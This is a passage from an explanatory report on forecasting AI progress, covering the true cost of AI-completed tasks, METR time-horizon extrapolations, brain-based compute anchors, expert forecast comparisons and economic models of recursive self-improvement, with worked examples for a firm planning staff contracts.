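They also measure the price per token, where a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. In a hypothetical case, an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 per attempt, while a new one costs $1 per million and uses 200,000. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of an attempt has doubled from 10 to 20 cents.

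The firm, however, pays for finished work. Suppose the old model succeeds on 30 per cent of tasks and the new one on 80 per cent, and an employee spends five dollars' worth of time checking each result. A completed task then costs 17 dollars with the old model and 6.50 with the new one. Nearly all of the saving comes from spending less time checking failed work, and only a few cents come from the price of tokens.

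METR has tried to measure the cost of results directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, costing roughly 2,500 dollars, for each one per cent gain in speed.

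Six AI models could each spend up to 10,000 dollars per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to 3,300 dollars. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. METR considers the cost of human work very uncertain, and one contest is a narrow test. Still, the low figures show that a rapid fall in token prices had not made AI cheaper than human researchers on larger budgets.

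### From benchmark success to real work

Suppose a firm wants an AI to do jobs that take its staff eight hours, and needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, but with the slope assumed earlier, its horizon at 80 per cent reliability is 2.4 hours. That has to grow 3.3-fold, which takes 7 months if horizons double every four months and 12 months if they double every seven. At 95 per cent reliability, the horizon is only 24 minutes and the wait is 17 to 30 months. The required reliability can therefore matter more than which of the two published doubling times is used.

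The calculation also assumes that the firm's jobs resemble METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that they do not, and that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. It cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because models that fail short, tidy software tasks are unlikely to manage long, messy ones, though the chart cannot be used to predict when models will manage the messy ones.

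The way developers train models gives a reason to expect better results on benchmarks than on other work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, which are also the easiest subjects to turn into benchmarks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at other kinds of tasks as well. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

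Tests on actual office work give similar results. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. He also reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon, the length of task that models complete with 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

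Naam's second finding matters more for a plan. If real jobs were as hard as benchmark tasks ten times as long, progress at work would lag by a constant 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time. If real-work horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay gets longer every year. But four months of data from one company cannot establish a slower trend. Staff also choose which jobs to give the models, and if they give better models harder jobs, the measured success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

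A firm can avoid that problem by testing each new model on the same set of jobs that the firm has already finished, along with the hours each job took and an agreed standard for acceptable work. The set has to be fairly large. With fifty jobs, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a rise from 45 to 50 per cent could easily be due to chance.

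## From computing trends to transformative machine intelligence

To get a date for transformative machine intelligence from a trend in chips or test scores, a forecaster has to pick a threshold, the level at which machines could do most of the important work people do. Forecasters have based thresholds on the rate at which a brain computes, the compute needed to train a system as capable as a brain, and the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. These thresholds are mostly guesses, even though the trends are fairly well measured.

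### Matching the brain's computing rate

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers already had programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so it would have to run a billion instructions a second to keep up.
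3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest. Moravec scaled by size, but he also gave neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by neuron count multiplies the retina's rate by only 1,000 and gives 10¹², a hundredth of his estimate. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had arrived at 10¹² in the 1970s by comparing switching operations in brains and circuits.

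Moravec predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the hardware needed for human-level intelligence in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots would not start to rival human intelligence until 2050.

Kurzweil used a higher figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he forecast that $1,000 would buy this much around 2023. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* how he got from there to a singularity in 2045. In his forecast, by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then match all living human brains, which Kurzweil puts at 10²⁶ calculations per second.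 By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, so a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil gave no clear reason why the threshold should be a billion times the capacity of all human brains instead of equal to it. His timeline also requires far too high a growth rate. A billionfold gain is 30 doublings, and price-performance would have to double every five months to fit them into about 13 years. The price-performance of AI chips has doubled every 2.6 years, and at that rate 30 doublings would take 78 years.

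Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about the brain's computing rate. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways to estimate this rate. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The second scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. The third uses the brain's energy budget and Landauer's limit to set an upper bound. The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, is based on how much information brain cells exchange.

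Carlsmith found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These estimates assume the right software, and a design unlike the brain might need much less.

Each power of ten takes 3.32 doublings, so a range of four powers of ten spans 13 years if price-performance doubles every year and 35 years if it doubles every 2.6 years. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 about $10,000 bought a chip that ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The table extrapolates forward and backward in time from that point to show when $10,000 buys each rate.

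| FLOP per second required | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.6 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 2017 | 2011 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2030 | 2046 |
| 10²¹ | 2043 | 2080 |

The dates in the table depend as much on the budget as on the brain estimate. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, already ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020, above Carlsmith's plausible range. If hardware had been the only thing missing, its owners could have run a human-level AI that year. The table therefore shows when fast enough hardware becomes cheap, and that hardware would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

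### A projection that has come due

In *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, Özkural (2011) applied the same reasoning to energy efficiency. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 5 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 6 billion for Nvidia's Fermi chips of the time. If chips improved by 85 per cent a year, as Nvidia projected, they would match the brain by 2023, or by 2026 at Koomey's slower historical rate.

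Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, or 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Özkural's threshold is 3.5 times higher, and chips improving by 40 per cent a year would reach it in 2026. However, a roughly tenfold gain in the H100's efficiency comes from specialised 16-bit circuits that Fermi did not have. Without that gain, the threshold would be 35 times higher than the H100's efficiency, and chips would reach it around 2033.

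The brain estimate matters even more. A brain uses about 20 watts, so Carlsmith's range corresponds to 0.5 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per second per watt. The H100 has already passed the bottom of that range. The top is far above the roughly 280 trillion that Ho and colleagues estimate as the limit for conventional chips. Depending on the brain estimate, conventional chips either reached brain-level efficiency by 2022 or may never reach it.

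Özkural thought that efficient hardware would let people run brain simulations even if the rest of AI research failed, provided that simulation projects were comprehensive enough. Nobody has yet produced a working simulation of a human brain.

### Biological anchors

Training a system takes much more compute than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a vision model needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but 10¹⁹ to train. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when developers could afford to train a system that matches the brain. Her 2020 biological anchors model starts from a brain-based estimate of the training compute required and lowers it over time as algorithms improve. It then compares this requirement with the compute developers can buy as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

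The simplest anchor is a human childhood and youth. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a language model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes six times as much, yet such models cannot do most of what a 30-year-old can. Either the brain does more computing than estimated here, or machines learn much less efficiently. Cotra also considered much larger anchors, up to all the computing that nervous systems performed during evolution.

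The weakest premise is this allowance for inefficient learning, because no experiment has measured it. Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in 4.3 years. If budgets and training times stop growing and only price-performance improves, at 30 per cent a year, they would need 26 years.

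Cotra's median estimate was about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that compute and algorithms then improved faster than she had assumed, and that analyses with newer trend data give about 2030. The trends moved the estimate two decades earlier in five years, with no new discovery about the brain. Sarma and colleagues also criticise the model because nobody has independently replicated it or systematically tried to break it, and because it assumes that a system with brain-level compute would have general intelligence.

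Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, defended the model as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it, and planners can sensibly use it that way. If even a high estimate of the compute required becomes affordable within the life of a plan, the planner should not count on a lack of compute to hold AI back.

### Extending time horizons to months and years

A forecaster can also extrapolate METR's time horizons, which requires no comparison with the brain. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and extends it using two of METR's doubling times, 89 days (measured since 2024) and 196 days (measured since 2019). A month is 167 working hours and a year is 2,000. The horizon at 80 per cent success is assumed to be a fifth as long, as in the earlier example.

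| Length of task | 50% success, 89 days | 50% success, 196 days | 80% success, 89 days | 80% success, 196 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | April 2028 |
| Month | January 2027 | February 2028 | August 2027 | May 2029 |
| Year | November 2027 | January 2030 | June 2028 | April 2031 |

The projected date when AI can complete year-long tasks with 50 per cent success shifts by more than two years depending on the doubling time chosen. The starting value is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

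The extrapolation assumes that longer tasks don't introduce new kinds of difficulty, such as having to remember why a colleague rejected a design seven months earlier. This assumption will be hard to check. At METR's usual four timed attempts per task, twenty year-long tasks would take eighty person-years to time, so the trend line will probably reach year-long tasks before anyone has a good test of them.

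### Whether more compute brings more intelligence

The most common objection to these methods is that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. Kurzweil conceded in Edge's interview *The Singularity* that the software was the more controversial part. Moravec answered that AI programs tend to improve at the pace researchers get faster machines. The economist Robin Hanson asked whose machines Moravec meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, he wrote in Hanson and Moravec (1998), a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

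AI companies have since concentrated compute in a few teams, and progress has been fast. This supports Moravec's emphasis on compute, but the same companies also hired many researchers, so it is unclear from this record how much of the progress came from compute and how much from talent.

Modern training allows a better reply to the objection. Carlsmith points out that training turns compute and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write. Researchers have also found scaling laws, in which each doubling of compute or data reduces a model's error by a consistent fraction. This makes compute a much better guide to software than it was in Moravec's day. But the error is usually in predicting text, and nobody has a formula for predicting from it how well a model can run a project.

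Even a capable AI would be one part of a larger system, so Amdahl's law applies. If it instantly does the work that fills 80 per cent of a research project's hours, and the rest has to happen in sequence, the project still takes a fifth as long as before. Fisher and Severini describe the general problem as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, and cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

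The history of electricity is also a reason to expect delay. American manufacturers adopted it two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. Optimists reply that software spreads much faster. ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months is weak evidence of a short delay, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory or a hospital around one.

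Charts of progress over very long periods have a different weakness, which is that someone has to choose the milestones. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, plotted the amount of functional DNA in major groups of organisms against the date each group arose. On a logarithmic scale, the points fell close to a straight line, with a doubling every 376 million years. They extended the line back to a single unit of DNA and concluded that life began 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth.

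Sharov and Gordon accept this result and suggest that life came from elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that evolution was faster at first, before the period their data cover. The choice of organisms also affects the result. By their own estimate, the amount of DNA in the most complex bacteria doubled only half as fast as in organisms with more complex cells. Kurzweil's charts of milestones have both problems. The records for chips and time horizons are less affected by selection because they follow a stated rule for what to include, but they cover much less time.

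Benchmarks leave out much of real work, and developers can train models to do well on them. Sarma and colleagues add that test questions sometimes turn up in training data. They describe one attempt at a broader measure, which scores AI on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. A straight line through these two scores reaches 100 per cent in early 2029. But GPT-5 still had severe deficits in long-term memory, and an average can rise for years while one essential ability hardly improves. The best reply to these objections is that scores on many different tests have risen together, including some with secret questions. This makes it unlikely that the progress is only an artefact, but it is weak evidence about abilities that none of the tests measure.

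### Is the outcome inevitable?

Fisher and Severini think the dispute is more about history than technology. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, from "skeptics", and say both sides have to take positions on questions that data cannot settle. These questions are whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether anyone could recognise it, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it.

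Bostrom used surveys of experts to support his forecast of human-level machines by mid-century. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of those asked responded to one of these surveys, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters ran. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer.

The skeptics' curves need the same scrutiny. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. Adoption in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent and is still rising. Modis presented his figure as a rough idea, but the error shows how hard it is to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve from early data.

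This critique is strong against the claim that a singularity is certain, but weaker against a forecast for the next five years, which needs no theory of history. Planners also do not have to decide whether a machine truly understands anything, because transformative machine intelligence is defined by the work it can do. Fisher and Severini give a more practical warning about competition, arguing that if such AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Heavy investment by AI companies is therefore poor independent evidence for early dates, since the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly out of fear of a rival.

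### Comparing current forecasts

Sarma and colleagues collected the forecasts below, which appear to differ by almost a century. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. The dates for Metaculus and AI Impacts are medians.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
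| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* scenario (2025) | AI automates AI research and capabilities rise rapidly | Late 2020s, as a scenario |
| Metaculus (early 2026) | An AI meets the site's own criteria for general AI | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (2025) | AI becomes comparable to a "technology of the century" | By 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
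| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The 2040 date comes from the panel's question, so it is not the panel's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. Metaculus has to set checkable criteria, and narrower criteria are easier to meet, so its date is probably earlier than it would be under a broader definition.

The last two rows come from the same survey of AI researchers, so the 69-year gap between them can't be due to asking different experts. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology. But machines that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, and 69 years is a long time for employers to adopt them. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. By comparison, developments in the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys made the first date 13 years earlier and the second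 48 years earlier.

Some disagreement about how fast AI will improve remains even when everyone answers the same precise question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 per cent and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

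Much of that disagreement concerns whether larger versions of current models will be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build its successors, and has said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan, so human-level AI needs a different design. He said in 2024 that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Other sceptics accept early dates for the technology but expect the economy to change slowly, so a forecast of human-level AI by 2030 is compatible with one of no major effect on jobs before 2045.

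Surveys, prediction sites and compute-based models have generally shifted towards earlier dates in recent years, although individual forecasters sometimes move theirs later. In 2020, the Metaculus median was about 2070. The shared direction is weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues suggest. They give it extra weight because the methods are independent, but the forecasters have all watched the same models come out.

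A planner can avoid the disagreement about definitions by writing down what AI has to do for the plan to change. Suppose a firm is about to sign a contract for office staff at the end of 2026, and would want fewer of them once AI completes month-long jobs 80 per cent of the time. If its jobs resemble METR's tasks, the table of time horizons gives August 2027 or May 2029, depending on the doubling time. Both dates fall well within a five-year contract, so the firm should negotiate the right to reduce staff numbers during the term. If the contract lasts two years, only the earlier date falls within it, and the firm has to decide how much it would pay for that right.

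## Whether AI progress would speed itself up

Forecasts based on time horizons assume that AI will keep improving at its past rate, but people did most of the research that produced that rate. If AI systems take over the research, the rate could rise.

### Solomonoff's argument

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of AI, argued that progress would then accelerate without limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity and gives it in Yudkowsky's wording. It runs roughly as follows:

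1. Researchers double the speed of computers every two years.
2. Machines as capable as people take over the research. After two years they have doubled computer speed, and they now run on the faster computers themselves.
3. They can do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on.

The times of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … years add up to 4, so computer speed would become infinite four years after machines match people. Hutter thinks physics probably rules out infinite speed. But today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the outcome could still look much like a singularity.

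The argument holds only if machines do all the research, every doubling takes the same amount of work, and faster computers speed up every part of that work.

Chip makers have needed about 15 per cent more research for each doubling of density than for the one before. With that increase, the doublings take 2, 1.15, 0.66 years and so on, which add up to 4.7 years. The singularity therefore comes only eight months later than if every doubling took the same amount of work.

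Work that faster computers can't speed up is a much bigger obstacle to a singularity. Suppose one year of every doubling goes into building a factory and making the new chips, and the remaining time halves with each doubling. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, getting ever closer to one year, so progress approaches twice its original speed without reaching a singularity.

The starting date is also somewhat unclear. Özkural recounts that Solomonoff listed seven milestones. The fifth is human-level AI, and the sixth is an AI equal to the whole computer science community. A machine that matches one researcher adds only one researcher to a large field, so the four years would begin only when its owners could run enough copies to replace the field.

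Hutter also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who looked for earlier jumps in growth. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that superhuman AI could shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. A jump as large as the earlier two would shorten it to between three weeks and three months, so a weekly doubling would require a larger jump than either. Two jumps are also too few to establish a pattern.

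### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a more general model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A. With research effort L, a common form of the model is

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive and effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

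AI adds a second effect, because better algorithms produce better AI models, which then contribute to the research. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to A^k. The growth rate is then proportional to A^d, where d = λk − β. Growth slows if d is negative, stays exponential if d is zero, and becomes hyperbolic if d is positive. If A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is g, then after t years it equals

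(1 − dgt)^(−1/d)

For positive d, this becomes infinite after 1/(dg) years. The table uses an initial growth rate of 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

| d | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 9.3 | 58 | 269 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 12 | 148 | 1,808 | 22,026 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 1,024 | 1.05 million | no finite value |
| 0.2 | 32 | no finite value | – | – |

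Small differences in d therefore determine whether a singularity occurs, and they are hard to detect early. With d at 0.1, the growth rate rises only from 50 to 67 per cent in the first five years. Solomonoff's argument corresponds to a d of 1, which is a very strong assumption.

In this model, an intelligence explosion need not follow once machines can design better machines, because d can be negative even if machines do all the research. I. J. Good thought an explosion would certainly follow.

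The exponent can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" if AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose two steps each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step too.

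### Arguments against a runaway

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He gave six reasons:

- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, so nothing special has to happen when machines pass it.
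- Being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns.
- AI systems tend to improve quickly at first and then run into diminishing returns.
- Intelligence may have limits, possibly not far above the human level.
- Some problems grow so fast that even exponential improvement in computers can't keep up.

The first two arguments have less force against the feedback model. In that model, machines can already do research, so running them faster gets more research done. Human-level ability matters only because people do the research now, and the model doesn't require it to be a special threshold.

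Walsh considered the point about learning one of the strongest. His evidence was that people had worked out every improvement to deep learning, the method behind current AI. AI agents have since found some improvements to training algorithms on their own, so the question is now how much they contribute.

The model already includes diminishing returns as β, and they prevent acceleration only if they outweigh AI's contribution. A limit on intelligence would eventually stop the growth, but nobody knows where that limit is.

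A program that checks every combination of yes-or-no choices illustrates the argument about hard problems. On a computer a thousand times as fast, it can handle only ten more choices in the same time. Some tasks will therefore stay out of reach. AI research may not be one of them, because programs often find good answers without checking every combination, as Walsh accepts.

The philosopher Thorstad points out in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. Linear gains can still keep progress accelerating if each extra point raises research output by a large enough percentage.

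In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), Jin, Ni and colleagues fitted a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of AI development, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. On their curve, the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough. A count of AI papers gave similar dates.

The curve fits the past closely, but it tracks the number of AI systems, not what they can do. If companies released fewer but much stronger models, the count would level off while AI continued to improve. The dates of peak growth also look unreliable. In separate fits, growth peaks in 2017 for academic systems, 2021 for collaborations between academia and industry, and 2022 for industry, yet the fit for all systems peaks in 2024. Growth in the total of these three groups can't peak after growth in each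 group has already peaked. Unless other developers explain the difference, at least one of the fits is wrong.

### Experiments, compute and factories

AI researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, leaving 10 per cent for final training runs. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the supply of chips stays the same, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

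How much this slows progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If a company divides its budget efficiently and spends a third of it on researchers, adding 1 per cent more researchers raises total research effort by about a third of 1 per cent. If that share of spending stayed constant, ten times as many researchers would multiply effort by about 2.2 (10 to the power of 1/3). But if every idea needs a fixed number of experiments and all the chips are already in use, extra researchers add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure which case applies was inconclusive.

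Algorithmic progress may depend on more training compute. One study found that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some improvements help only in ever larger models, AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips would get less from each new idea. Good training data could also run short, although AI might help produce more of it.

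Expanding the supply of chips and electricity takes years. Local opposition adds to the delay, and it ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Revenue from AI can pay for more chips, which creates another feedback loop. This loop is slower than the software loop, and its strength depends on how much more customers buy as AI improves or gets cheaper.

Software progress could still accelerate rapidly for a time despite these bottlenecks. That acceleration could be narrow, with AI getting much better at tasks a computer can check while improving more slowly at the rest. AI research might then speed up with little effect on the wider economy.

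### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

A broad acceleration should eventually appear in national statistics. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests for such an acceleration. They include rising productivity growth and a rise in capital's share of income, the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. He concluded that an economic singularity was not near. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

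Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It kept three of Nordhaus's six and dropped two because they are hard to measure. It also dropped the sixth, a rising ratio of capital to output, because an acceleration could move the ratio either way. The ratio might rise at first if firms buy a lot of equipment before automation raises output, then fall as each machine produces more.

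The lab now follows 12 indicators. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. The lab rated output growth and productivity growth, the most direct measures of an economic singularity, as neutral.

The lab rates each indicator by simulating how the indicator would have varied if its trend had stopped in 2010. A current value counts as strong evidence if it exceeds 95 per cent of the simulated values, and as at least mild evidence if it exceeds 80 per cent. Six of the 12 indicators reached at least the mild level, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. But an indicator that has risen for decades will tend to reach these levels just by continuing to rise, and the lab notes that both strong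 indicators continue their historical upward trends. Its conclusion that there is "no decisive evidence" is therefore reasonable.

A planner should not wait for these statistics to change, since AI research could accelerate well before the economy does.

### What AI contributes to AI research

AI companies have published several measures of how they use AI in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from chatbots that produced short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), an article on the same report, gives the share of Anthropic's code written by its AI, Claude. The blogger Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of researchers' daily spending on coding agents. The table combines these with figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

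| Measure | Result | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | 80 per cent, up from under 5 | Coding is only part of research |
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 figure | More code need not mean more progress |
| Productivity gain estimated by Anthropic's staff | About 4-fold | Staff judge their own work |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 64 per cent, up from 50 for 2025 models | Covers single decisions, not whole projects |
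| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | Must have started at 1 per cent or less |
| Daily agent spending of the median OpenAI researcher | About $600 in late August 2026, near zero in February | Counts the cost, not the results |

The eightfold rise in code is compatible with a much smaller gain in research. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and now writes it eight times as fast. The whole job then takes 56 per cent as long, a 1.8-fold gain. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Those figures may be too high, because a 2025 study that measured the effect directly found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

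Tests of AI working alone give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In one study, AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones. Another found AI had weaknesses in judging which research was promising and in carrying it out.

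METR tested AI agents on the public contest to train a small language model faster, and the agents made only small gains. According to The Decoder, human contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR started the agents from the 78th record, after people had already found most of the improvements, so the agents' small gains partly reflect how little was left to improve.

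Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If agents mainly pick the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements, as several researchers have observed, their first gains on a problem will be a poor guide to later ones. A new model might find harder improvements, so researchers have to check this again with each generation.

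### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues use the available data to estimate how much AI would have to contribute for a self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, while the number of staff and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore required about a doubling of research effort.
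2. A doubling of efficiency has the same effect as a doubling of training compute, so it adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. For AI to supply the next doubling of research effort by itself, those 4.5 points have to double the effort. That takes about 15 per cent more research effort per point, compounded continuously.

They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of AI's actual contribution. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9 per cent to their productivity. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly 12-fold increase.

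The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. Anthropic's staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Engineers are also only one input to research. If they account for a third of spending, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Another estimate of the growth is tenfold a year, which lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the 3 per cent estimate would not.

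The available evidence therefore suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but the margin is small compared with the errors in the estimates. The estimates also average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the newest models may contribute more per point. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

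Forecasters also give acceleration a modest chance. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, gave a median of 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without people. His forecast is about automation, which doesn't guarantee acceleration.

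A planner can keep a steady trend as the main forecast and check separately what an acceleration would change. On the slower trend used for the firm with the office contract, AI would complete month-long jobs 80 per cent of the time by May 2029. If time horizons started growing three times as fast at the beginning of 2028, AI would reach that level by about June 2028, within even a two-year contract signed at the end of 2026. The firm therefore has some reason to pay for the right to reduce staff numbers even if it trusts the slower trend.

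## How a firm can time its investment

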